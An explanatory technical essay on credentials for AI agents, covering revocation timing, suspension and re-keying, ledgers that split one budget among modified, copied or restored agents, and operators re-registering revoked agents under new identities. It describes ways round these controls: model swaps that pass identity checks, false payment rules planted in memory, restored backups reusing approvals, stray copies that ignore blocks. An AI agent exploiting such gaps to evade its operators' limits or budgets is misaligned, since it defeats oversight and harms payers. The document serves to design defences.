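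Fernandez avoids the question by judging validity at the time of verification. Once an institution's key is revoked, everything signed with it fails, no matter how old it is. This is sensible for tokens, since a thief may have issued some that are still in use. But institutions sign their audit records with the same key, so if it is stolen in November and then revoked, the records from October also fail verification.

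ATP relies on the stated reason for the revocation. If the owner retired the agent, its past actions remain trustworthy. If someone may have stolen a key, all its past actions become suspect, because the theft may have happened long before the revocation. An investigator then knows to be careful but has no basis for treating October's orders differently from November's.

*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes dating receipts by a public log's clock instead of the signer's. Each service that an agent calls signs a receipt and submits it to an append-only log, which records when it added the entry. If someone steals the service's key, a registry lists the key's revocation time. Receipts logged before then remain valid, and later ones fail even if the thief backdates them, because the thief cannot backdate the log entry.

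Figuera's rule covers services' keys, but it would also work for orders signed by an agent if suppliers logged each order on arrival. Suppose Tuesday morning was the last time the firm knew the purchasing agent's key was safe, and the registrar revoked the key at noon on Thursday. The result for each order depends on whose timestamp is used and when the cut-off is.

| Date on the order | Date in the log | Signer's date, cut-off Thursday | Log's date, cut-off Thursday | Log's date, cut-off Tuesday |
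|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Monday | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Monday | Friday | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| Wednesday | Wednesday | Accept | Accept | Reject |

The log's date shows that the second order is suspicious. The Wednesday order is harder to judge, because either the agent or the thief could have signed it. Figuera acknowledges that forgeries logged between the theft and the recorded revocation will pass. Moving the cut-off back to Tuesday catches them but also rejects the agent's genuine orders from Wednesday, which then need other evidence, such as the firm's own purchasing records. RFC 5280 already lets an issuer record both dates, since a revocation list entry can include, alongside the revocation date, an "invalidity date" for when the issuer knows or suspects the compromise happened.

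Delays can cause owners to reject genuine receipts or accept invalid ones. Figuera allows a service to submit receipts in the background, so a genuine receipt signed just before the revocation may reach the log too late and fail. Owners may also use a copy of the registry that is up to 24 hours old, so they could accept a receipt from a key that has since been revoked.

Code-signing systems have long used independent timestamps to show that a signature predates a revocation, although Figuera presents the use of the log's time as new. This precedent is a reason to expect the rule to work. The receipts, however, are untried, since Figuera reports that no services have adopted them.

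### Whether a suspended agent may get a new key

Hood's ban on certificates for suspended agents also covers new keys. It prevents an attacker who controls a suspended agent from getting a new certificate, and it prevents automatic renewal from issuing one before anyone has approved the agent's return.

The rule is inconvenient when the agent was suspended because its key was stolen. The registrar has to reinstate the agent before it can issue the new certificate, so for a short time the agent is active and its only certificate is for the stolen key. The thief could use that certificate, so the registrar should revoke it before reinstating the agent. During the suspension, the firm can generate the new key pair and have two employees approve its fingerprint, so that the request is ready to send as soon as the agent is active.

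A safer rule would let the registrar approve a new key during the suspension but withhold its certificate. The registrar could then reinstate the agent, retire the old key and issue the new certificate in a single step. Hood's rules don't provide for this, and Fane's don't specify whether a suspended agent may register a new key.

With pre-rotation, the owner can replace the key without an issuer's permission, so a registrar can't prevent a suspended agent from getting a new key. Services then have to look up suspensions by agent identifier each time, because a suspension recorded only against the old key wouldn't cover the new one.

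## Re-issuing a credential to a changed, copied or restored agent

If a firm replaces its purchasing agent's language model, the agent can still present the same certificate, and its signatures will still verify. But a supplier may have approved the agent because of how it behaved under the old model. The same problem arises when someone edits the agent's prompt, adds a tool, copies the agent to a second server or restores it from a backup.

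### An identity that outlasts the software

An agent that works for several years will probably change models several times. In Wang and colleagues' design, an agent keeps the same identifier when its software, machine or keys change. But after a software update, a service reassesses any login it accepted earlier, so a supplier can refuse a purchasing agent's orders until someone has reviewed the new model.

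*Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (Zhao and Zhao, 2026) defines an agent as its identity record, its memory, and a "body" of code, prompts and tools, and treats the model and the server as replaceable. Editing a prompt creates a new version of the body within the same history, but changing the model does not change the version number. In one live case, Zhao and Zhao moved an agent to a new host and a different chat service, and switched it from Codex to Claude. The agent kept its identity, memory and past task numbers.

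That shows an agent's records can survive a change of model. Zhao and Zhao acknowledge that it doesn't show the agent will behave the same way, which is what a payment service most needs to know.

### A credential that lapses when the configuration changes

An attacker can swap an agent's model without touching its key or certificate, so identity checks won't detect the change. This is the case for tying a credential to the agent's configuration. In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026), the agent's organisation writes the approved model, the tool list and a hash of the system prompt (the agent's standing instructions) into the agent's identity token. Each request carries a signed report of what the agent is running, which the receiving organisation compares with the token.

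In a simulation, this check raised the share of attacks stopped to 100 percent, from 0 percent for a swapped model, 81 percent for a tampered tool, and 27 percent for an edited prompt. However, the simulation compared values inside one program and didn't use signed reports. On a real network, an attacker who controlled both the server and the key could report the approved model while running another.

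In *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, Zhou (2026) proposes a certificate bound to an agent's capabilities, which Zhu and Wang cite as a precedent. The certificate contains a hash of each tool's name, version, code and permissions, so new memories don't affect the hash. The verifier hashes the agent's current tools and allows access only if the two hashes match. If the firm gives the purchasing agent a web browser, the agent loses access until a person or organisation authorises the new set of tools.

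The certificate also names the model, but hashing the tools can't reveal a swapped model. Zhou's software check reruns the declared model on recorded inputs and compares the outputs. If an agent passes *n* independent checks, then with 99 percent confidence its model departs from the declared one on at most 1 − 0.01^(1/*n*) of similar prompts. For 100 checks, that limit is 4.5 percent. A malicious model that misbehaved on one order in a thousand would pass all 100 checks about 90 percent of the time. The method also needs a model that gives nearly the same output each time it runs on the same input. Among the nine models Zhou tested, similarity between repeated runs ranged from 0.169 to 0.987, where 1 means identical.

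Binding a credential to an exact configuration can be too strict, because even a harmless bug fix stops the agent. It can also miss important changes. For closed-source tools, Zhou hashes only the public description, so a vendor could change what a tool does without changing the hash. The hash also leaves out the agent's memory, where an attacker could plant a false payment rule. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) adds that a tool call can create a new account or credential with its own powers while the tool list stays the same.

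### Choosing which changes a grant can survive

*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) proposes a middle course in which each grant lists the kinds of change it can survive and sets a fixed limit on what the agent may do. Any other kind of change suspends the grant before the agent's next protected action, even a minor one.

Below the ceiling, the system can reduce the agent's authority freely but can increase it only when specified evidence supports the increase. If *B* is the set of actions the ceiling permits and *P* is the set the system proposes to allow, the agent may take only the actions in both sets, *P* ∩ *B*. Suppose the purchasing agent's ceiling is $5,000 per invoice. A long run of successful orders might justify raising its current limit from $500 to $5,000, but only a new grant from the firm could raise it to $8,000.

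The firm could let the grant survive bug fixes but not a change of model. It could also end the grant when the agent starts a new phase of work, such as moving from drafting orders to sending them, even if the software is unchanged. Zhang and Zhang haven't measured how often their scheme would suspend an agent unnecessarily.

*Anumati* (2026) proposes a protocol for recording agents' consent to services' policies. The protocol keeps an agent's record under a lasting identifier but ties each consent to a hash of the agent's model, tools and reasoning settings, so a service can check whether any of these have changed. Services can choose how strict to be. A financial service, for example, might require fresh consent after any change.

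A purchasing agent whose software changes should keep its identifier but lose its permission to make payments until someone approves the new configuration.

### Dividing one budget among successors

The October 2026 paper by Zhu and Wang on self-modifying agents opens with the example of an agent that may spend 100 units and produces two improved versions of itself. Each version passes review and inherits the full grant, so together they can spend 200. Each approval looks correct on its own, and the mistake appears only when someone adds up the budgets. The two versions could also combine their permissions to do something nobody authorised, such as leaking confidential data if one can read it and the other can send messages outside the firm.

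Zhu and Wang call their remedy authorisation succession. A ledger that the agents can't alter records each approved version of an agent, and a gateway checks the ledger before every protected action. Each version gets an identifier computed from its configuration, its parent, its line of descent and a serial number that the ledger never reuses. If *B* is the original grant, *S* is everything that all versions have spent under it, and *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on are the amounts the active versions have left, the ledger requires

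*S* + *r*₁ + *r*₂ + … ≤ *B*

The ledger handles four kinds of change:

| Change | Old credential | Remaining budget | Record of descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | The gateway refuses it once the successor is active | The successor gets no more than what is left | The successor's parent is the old version |
| Split | The gateway refuses it once the successors are active | The successors share what is left | All the successors have the same parent |
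| Rollback | The gateway refuses the current version's credential and any saved with the old files | The restored version gets no more than the current version has left | The restored version is a new child of the current one |
| Fresh independent grant | It must already be inactive, and it stays so | The new grant sets a new budget | A new line begins, with no parent |

To replace an agent, the ledger blocks the old version and activates the new one in a single step, so the two can never spend at the same time. In one test, the old version had spent 90 of 100 units, and the ledger let the successor spend only the remaining 10. An agent can't approve its own successor, because the approval must come from a party under separate control.

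In a split, the new budgets can't total more than the old version had left. If it had spent 25 of its 100 units, for example, its successors could receive 40 and 35. The prototype also lets only one active version hold each permission, so the firm couldn't run two purchasing agents with the same permission to pay invoices, but it could define a separate permission for each plant.

#### Unrecorded copies

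Someone can also copy an agent without recording the copy in the ledger. Zhao and Zhao point out that copying an agent's folder to a second server produces two agents with the same identifier, so the identifier can't show which is the rightful successor. When they move an agent, they block the old copy before starting the new one, and the old copy must stay blocked even if it reconnects later.

The block works only on systems that enforce it. If a stray copy of the purchasing agent has a working password for a supplier's website, it can keep ordering until someone cancels the password. Giving each authorised copy its own key and budget lets an operator stop one without stopping the others.

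### Why an old copy must not regain its old authority

Suppose the firm backs up the purchasing agent on Monday, when the agent has 100 units to spend. The agent spends 90 by Thursday, and on Friday the firm restores Monday's backup after a bad update. If this also restored the agent's old authority, the agent could spend another 100 units, for a total of 190 under a grant of 100. It would also regain any permission withdrawn since Monday.

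*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that restoring an agent from a saved state can let it reuse a single-use approval, unless the service keeps its own record of which approvals have been used.

Under Zhu and Wang's rules, the restored agent gets a new serial number and therefore a new identifier, even if every file matches. Approvals issued to Monday's version don't apply to it, so it needs a new one, and it can receive at most the 10 units that Friday's version had left. The firm can go back to software it trusts without undoing what has happened since.

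A rollback also can't bypass the revocation of an ancestor, so the agent then needs a new, independent grant from an authority outside its control. The ledger accepts such a grant only when no version of the agent is active. Total spending can then exceed the original 100 units, but only because someone with the power to grant more has decided to. A separate ceiling still limits how much the active versions can hold at any time.

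The prototype's record of a fresh grant has no field for the earlier version that supplied the agent's software, so the agent appears to investigators to have no past. The registrar should add a link to that version and mark it as history only, so that the link carries no authority.

### Tests of authorisation succession

Zhu and Wang registered 32 decisions in advance, of which the ledger should allow 14 and refuse 18. Most involved changes to one part of an agent, such as its code, model or memory policy. The rest covered replacements, splits, rollbacks and similar cases. The researchers ran each decision through two ways of sending commands to the ledger, and all 64 replays gave the expected answer. They also compared the scheme with simplified versions of other rules:

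| Rule | Correct decisions out of 32 |
|---|---|
| Keep the grant for as long as the session lasts | 14 |
| Refuse any version that isn't identical to the old one | 18 |
| Refuse agents whose delegation path someone has revoked | 23 |
| Check each successor separately against a fixed ceiling | 29 |
| Authorisation succession | 32 |

The session rule accepted everything and the exact-match rule refused everything, which explains their scores. A firm using exact matching could still approve each harmless change by hand. Checking successors separately failed in only three cases, but one was the copied budget. Because the researchers chose the cases, the scores don't show how often each rule would fail in practice.

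The researchers also tried the ledger with two public systems. One was OurArk's Genesis and Enoch (Enoch is the software Zhao and Zhao used). The other was the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that modifies its own code. In each system, they produced a changed descendant and restarted it as a separate process. The gateway accepted the descendant and refused its predecessor. Replaying the 32 decisions on each system gave another 64 correct answers, but these involved only two descendants. The researchers wrote the Darwin Gödel Machine's edit themselves and didn't run its full self-improvement loop.

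The guarantees hold only if every protected action passes through the gateway. If the purchasing agent can also place orders by email, the ledger can't limit what it spends that way. The prototype also doesn't authenticate callers. It checks that an approval names a party under separate control, but not that the approval came from that party. Anyone who could send it commands might therefore pose as an approver, so a real deployment would need signatures or a similar check.

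### Returning the purchasing agent with a new model

Suppose the firm's investigation had found that the purchasing agent's model was misreading bank details. The firm installs a new model, tests it and wants to start using the agent again on Monday.

This is both a reinstatement and a re-issuance. The registrar reinstates the agent identifier, because the agent's owner and history haven't changed. The issuers then provide a new certificate and tokens, because approval of the old configuration doesn't cover the new model. The agent should also get a new key, even though nobody stole the old one. Otherwise, a leftover copy of the faulty version could use the new certificate.

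Zhu and Wang's ledger has no reversible suspension. Once it blocks a version, that version can never become active again, and only an active version can have a successor. If the firm had blocked the faulty version there on Thursday, the agent could return only under a new grant, which would break its line of descent.

A better arrangement is to suspend the identifier at the registrar, leave the ledger entry active and make the gateway check both. While the identifier is suspended, the firm can revoke the old certificate and replace the faulty version in the ledger. The registrar reinstates the identifier and issues the new certificate only after that, so the faulty version is never able to act.

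If the agent had a monthly budget of $60,000 and had spent $42,000, the new version starts with $18,000. The record should show:

| Entry | What to record |
|---|---|
| Agent identifier and owner | Both unchanged |
| Suspension | When it began, who ordered it and the fault that caused it |
| Configuration | Hashes of the old and new versions, with a note that the model changed |
| Approval | Who tested the new model, what they tested and who approved it |
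| Credentials | When the old certificate and tokens ended, and the details of the new ones |
| Budget | $42,000 spent and $18,000 left |
| Reinstatement | When it took effect, who ordered it and the reason, "returned with a new model" |

The reason shouldn't be "cleared", because the investigation found a fault. Each later order should carry the version number as well as the agent identifier, so an investigator can tell which model placed it.

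The agent's earlier successes are weak evidence of how the new model will perform, so the firm could start the agent with a $500 payment limit and raise it as the agent proves reliable. Suppliers' restrictions on the agent should stay in force until those suppliers have reviewed the change.

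## Coming back under a new identity after revocation

Revocation permanently ends an agent's identifier, but the owner still has the software and can register it as a new agent. If the registrar revoked the agent for stealing, the owner would rather start with a clean record, whereas an owner who returns a repaired agent to service usually wants its record to continue.

Suppose the haulage company's freight agent takes customers' payments in advance, passes most of the money to carriers and keeps a fee. One month it keeps all the money, and the registrar revokes its identifier. A week later the company registers the same software under another name. When the manufacturing firm next looks for someone to ship its parts, it finds a freight agent with no complaints against it.

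### What AGTP records about a returning agent

Under Hood's rules, the freight agent can return only with a new founding record. In the June 28, 2026 version, that record names the owner but has no field for an agent that the new one replaces. Later versions may have added one.

The protocol lets an operator name a successor when deprecating an agent, but not when revoking one.

The owner's name does not reliably link a new agent to a revoked one. Hood lets the owner field hold a person or a team, so the haulage company could enter "Freight Operations" the first time and "Logistics Desk" the second. The highest of Hood's three trust tiers requires stronger evidence, such as control of an internet domain, but a new domain costs only about $10 a year. An organisation's published list of its agents must also leave out any that are suspended or revoked. A customer can request a revoked agent's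 history only by giving that agent's identifier, which the new agent's record does not contain.

Hood has a separate rule for labels, the readable names that people use for agents. A label such as "freight-booking" becomes available again 90 days after the registrar revokes or deprecates the agent that had it, and the same organisation may take it back. Hood intends the rule to stop a new agent from inheriting the old one's trust history. But the haulage company wants to lose its history, and it can register under a different label the same day. After the 90 days, the old label may lead to a different agent, so customers who recognise agents by label should store the identifier instead.

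### Why newcomers end up distrusted

Friedman and Resnick (2001) analysed this problem in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*. In their model, members of a large population repeatedly meet in random pairs. Both do well if they cooperate, but each can gain by cheating the other. Players can see what someone has done under their current name, but anyone can take a new name for free.

If players treated newcomers as well as they treat people with good records, cheating would have no lasting penalty, because a cheat could change names and be treated well again. Cooperation can survive if newcomers have to put up with worse treatment for a while, which Friedman and Resnick call paying their dues. A cheat who changes names has to go through this period again, but unfortunately every honest newcomer has to go through it too.

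Friedman and Resnick prove that, in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes and can freely take new names, no arrangement achieves much more cooperation than distrusting newcomers. A customer can therefore have good reason to distrust a new agent without any evidence against it.

### When cheating and restarting pays

*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent whose reputation brings in business. A better reputation raises the future income the agent's owner would lose by cheating, but it also raises the amount of customers' money that the agent holds and can steal.

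The calculation is simplest when reputations change so slowly that an agent's volume of business is almost fixed. Cheating once and restarting under a new identity then pays if

θ*V* − *R* + β*fN* / (1 − β) > *fV* / (1 − β)

*V* is the money the agent handles each month, *f* is its fee as a share of that money, and θ is the share it could steal. *R* is the cost of restarting under a new identity, *N* is a newcomer's monthly volume, and β is the value today of a dollar earned next month. The left side is the proceeds of one theft, minus the restart cost, plus the fees earned afterwards under the new name. The right side is the value of staying honest forever. This version applies when a newcomer handles too little money for a second theft to cover the restart cost.

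This example uses the paper's baseline settings and assumes that the largest possible volume is $100,000 a month. The freight agent earns a 6 percent fee and could steal 70 percent of what it handles. Restarting costs $5,000, and a newcomer handles $1,000 a month. The owner values a dollar next month at 90 cents today.

| Monthly volume | Value of staying honest | Value of cheating and restarting |
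|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | $18,000 | $16,540 |
| $44,600 | $26,760 | $26,760 |
| $60,000 | $36,000 | $37,540 |

Cheating becomes profitable once the agent handles more than $44,600 a month. Customers who send it more work because of its good record may therefore make theft worthwhile.

Gatta and colleagues then add a deposit, which blockchain markets call a stake. The owner sets aside a fraction of the volume and loses it if the agent cheats. Suppose the deposit is 10 percent of the volume and locking it up costs the owner 3 percent of the deposit a month. At a volume of $60,000, staying honest is now worth $34,200 and cheating about $31,500. The break-even volume rises to about $150,000, which is more than the agent can ever handle.

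The result depends heavily on the restart cost and on how much the owner cares about the future:

| Value today of a dollar next month | Restart cost | Deposit | When cheating pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 cents | $5,000 | None | Above $44,600 a month |
| 90 cents | $5,000 | 10% | Never |
| 90 cents | Nothing | None | At any volume |
| 90 cents | Nothing | 10% | At any volume |
| 95 cents | $5,000 | None | Never |
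| 95 cents | Nothing | None | Below $26,600 a month |

When restarting is free, a newcomer can steal $700, drop the name and do the same next month, instead of earning $60 in fees. In the last row, established agents stay honest and small ones cheat, so customers would be right to distrust newcomers, as in Friedman and Resnick's model. The fifth row is reassuring only if the owner expects to stay in business, because a company close to bankruptcy may put very little value on next month's earnings.

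These figures also apply only if a restarted agent stays small. If it instead handled $1,000 a month for six months and then regained its old volume, cheating would be profitable at volumes above about $12,300 a month. The deposit needed to prevent cheating at every volume would rise from about 8 percent to about 40 percent. How quickly customers trust an agent with no record therefore matters as much as the price of a new identity.

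Gatta and colleagues also solved the full model on a computer, letting reputations change over time. The simple break-even line was almost exact when each new rating counted for 0.1 percent of a reputation, and became less accurate as that share rose to 20 percent. Larger deposits and greater patience generally narrowed the range of reputations at which cheating is profitable.

A forced restart also generally deterred cheating better than letting the agent continue under its old name with a damaged reputation. That supports revocation as a penalty, since revocation destroys a long record. But in this comparison, the agent that kept its name lost only part of its score, and the length of its record still counted in its favour. The model leaves out a third possibility, in which the agent gets a new identifier but the theft stays on its owner's record. That would probably deter cheating more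 than either of the other two.

The paper has no data from real agent markets, so its dollar equivalents are illustrations. It is more useful for showing which changes would help and in which direction.

### Why open registries are exposed

ERC-8004, proposed in August 2025, is a design for registering agents on the Ethereum blockchain. As Gatta and colleagues describe it, each agent gets a token that records the address controlling it, and customers can attach public feedback to that token. Anyone can register, and the registry doesn't establish which person or company controls the address.

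The owner of an agent with a bad reputation can therefore abandon its token and register another with little technical effort. The old feedback remains public, but it applies to a token nobody uses any more. The same owner can also run several agents at once and have them give one another good feedback.

A market can reduce the temptation by limiting what an agent can steal. ERC-8183, a related draft, holds a customer's payment in escrow until an evaluator accepts or rejects the work. In the freight example, cheating would be unprofitable at every volume if the share the agent could steal fell from 70 to 60 percent, and the owner wouldn't have to lock up any money. However, the evaluator has to be honest, and a freight agent may need the payment to pay carriers before the goods arrive.

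### Deposits and probation

A deposit works even if nobody knows who the owner is, which makes it attractive for open registries. But it has to be large to deter an owner who cares only about this month's income. With the same settings, Gatta and colleagues' formula gives a deposit of about 61 percent of volume. For an agent handling $100,000 a month, that deposit would cost the owner about $1,825 a month, or 30 percent of the agent's fees.

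A large company could probably afford this, but a two-person start-up might not. Friedman and Resnick found the same drawback in entry fees, which let customers trust newcomers but keep out people who expect to earn little. Gatta and colleagues add that larger deposits lead honest agents to put less effort into their service, because each extra customer is worth less to them.

A deposit scheme also needs rules for when an owner loses the deposit. If every revocation meant losing it, an owner whose agent was hijacked would lose the money as well as the agent. Forfeited deposits should go to the victims, because a registrar that kept them would profit from revoking agents. The owner should have a chance to respond before any money is paid out.

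Probation caps how much a new agent may handle until it has built up a record. The owner needs no capital, and with a $1,000 cap the freight agent could steal at most $700 in a month. But an honest owner never recovers the income lost during probation, whereas it would get a deposit back. An honest newcomer that could have handled $20,000 a month from the start would lose $6,840 in fees over six months at $1,000.

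A longer probation adds less deterrence than one might expect. In the example where the agent wins back its old volume, extending probation from six months to twelve raises the break-even volume only from about $12,300 to $18,300, because this owner puts little value on income a year away. An owner can also avoid the wait by registering spare agents early enough that they finish probation before they are needed. Registrars can make this harder by measuring probation in completed jobs instead of days, provided that they ignore jobs the spare agents do for each other.

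### Sanctions on the owner

A registrar could record each revocation against the agent's owner and then refuse that owner's new applications or require a larger deposit, so renaming the agent would no longer help. Concordium's *CIS-8004*, a specification for an agent registry on its blockchain, includes the owner's account, the time of revocation and an optional reason in each agent's record. A service could use those fields to look for earlier revocations under the same account, but would miss those under the owner's other accounts.

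Shell companies create the same problem on a larger scale. The haulage company's owners can set up a new company for a few hundred dollars and have it register the agent. In the freight example, adding $300 to the restart cost raises the break-even volume by only $3,000 a month.

To catch this, the registrar has to identify the people who control each company (its beneficial owners). Public records may not be enough. In March 2025 the US Treasury exempted American companies from a rule requiring them to report their beneficial owners. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a rule giving the general public access to beneficial-ownership registers, because it intruded too far on privacy. A registrar would therefore often have to collect and check documents itself, as banks do. A determined applicant can still pay someone else to pose as the owner, but that costs more than filing a form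 and gives investigators a person to question.

Owner-level sanctions can also affect agents that did nothing wrong. A company with 200 agents shouldn't lose them all because a thief hijacked one. The sanction should depend on the reason for the revocation. An owner who promptly reported a hijacking might face no penalty, a careless one might have to pay larger deposits, and one who planned a theft might face a ban. Owners need a way to appeal, since a mistake by the registrar would affect their whole business.

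#### Verified owners and privacy

Checking owners' identities creates a record of who runs which agent. Such a record is reasonable for an agent that handles other people's money, but more troubling for a journalist whose agent requests public records or a patient whose agent compares clinics.

Friedman and Resnick suggested a way to prevent restarts without identifying people to the market. An issuer gives each person one pseudonym that they can't replace, using a technique called a blind signature:

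1. The issuer checks who the person is and confirms that they don't already have a pseudonym for this market.
2. The person's software creates a random identifier and disguises it mathematically.
3. The issuer signs the disguised identifier without being able to read it, and records that this person has had their one signature.
4. The software removes the disguise, which leaves a valid signature on the original identifier.

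Customers can see that a pseudonym is genuine, and a cheat can't get a second one. Even the issuer can't tell which pseudonym belongs to whom. An owner could register all of its agents under one pseudonym, so a revocation would carry over to the owner's next agent.

The same secrecy prevents victims from finding out who owns the agent, so they can't sue the owner. An honest person who loses the pseudonym, or has it stolen, also can't get a replacement. This method therefore suits markets where a bad rating is punishment enough. The registrar should be able to identify the owner of any agent that takes payment in advance.

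### Tying identities to hardware

Drake's draft proposes registering an agent with a security chip or USB security key. The manufacturer puts a unique private key in each device and designs it so that nobody can copy the key out. When an agent enrols, the registrar computes a fingerprint of the device's public key and checks the registry for another identity with the same fingerprint. The registrar then sends a challenge that only that device can answer.

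A device can support only one identity within a namespace (a separately run part of the system), even after that identity is retired. Drake includes this rule to prevent "reputation laundering", in which an owner uses a new identity to escape a bad record.

The rule works much better against a crowd of fake agents than against one returning cheat. Someone who wants 10,000 hardware-backed identities needs 10,000 devices, but the haulage company needs only one more. A USB security key costs around $50, which raises the break-even volume in the freight example from $44,600 to $45,100.

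An owner may not need to buy anything. Drake also accepts agents with ordinary software keys, at the lowest trust tier, and suggests that registrars start with a limit of 20 enrolments an hour from each internet address, which still allows 480 a day. Cloud operators can create virtual security chips, which get a tier of their own. A service can refuse both tiers, but that would also turn away honest agents that run in the cloud without a physical device.

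The same device can also enrol again in another namespace, and any organisation with a domain can run one. Drake plans a shared namespace in which one registry would compare devices across all registrars, but in the May 2026 draft it still needed a governing body. Services can't make the comparison themselves because they don't have access to the fingerprints.

Hardware-backed identities would also cause problems for honest owners. A firm that buys a used server may find its chip permanently tied to the previous owner's retired agent. An owner who loses an agent's only device can't recover the identity and has to start again with no history, just as a cheat would. A firm that wants hardware-backed identities for 60 agents needs at least 60 devices.

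Drake makes agents recognisable across services, on the grounds that the reasons for protecting human pseudonyms, such as dignity and free expression, don't apply to software. But many agents act for one person. If someone's agent uses the same identifier at a pharmacy, a bank and a dating site, those services could combine what they know about that person. The draft restricts access to hardware fingerprints and lets agents choose which verified attributes to reveal, but the identifier stays the same everywhere.

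### Public logs of descent

Registrars could instead require each new agent to name the one it descends from, and publish the answers. Drake's draft has a limited version of this. When an agent moves to another namespace, the old and new records point to each other. Drake advises reputation services to carry the agent's reputation across the link, but to discount it because the connection is less certain. An agent with a bad record can avoid being linked to it by enrolling as a newcomer.

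A registrar can look for undeclared connections between a new applicant and a revoked agent, but similar software is weak evidence. Thousands of honest firms may run the same open-source agent, and a dishonest operator can change the code's hash by editing one character. A shared bank account is better evidence, because the operator needs an account to receive the stolen money.

The registrar could also ask every applicant whether they or anyone who controls their company has had an agent's credentials revoked. Some will lie, but if a false answer is grounds for revocation, the registrar can act when it discovers the lie, without waiting for another theft.

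A log of descent, which links an agent's new identifier to its old one, would probably be most useful to honest owners. An owner whose agent was hijacked may also have to return under a new identifier if the registrar revoked the old one instead of replacing the key. If the old agent had two years of good orders, its owner has good reason to declare the connection.

Registrars could therefore let an owner either name the earlier agent and accept its full record, including the reason for the revocation, or register the new agent as a newcomer with a low limit. An honest owner returning after a hijacking could then avoid most of the probation, while the haulage company would get a newcomer's terms at best. A business that is really new has no earlier agent to name, so the registrar should let it post a refundable deposit if it doesn't want to wait.
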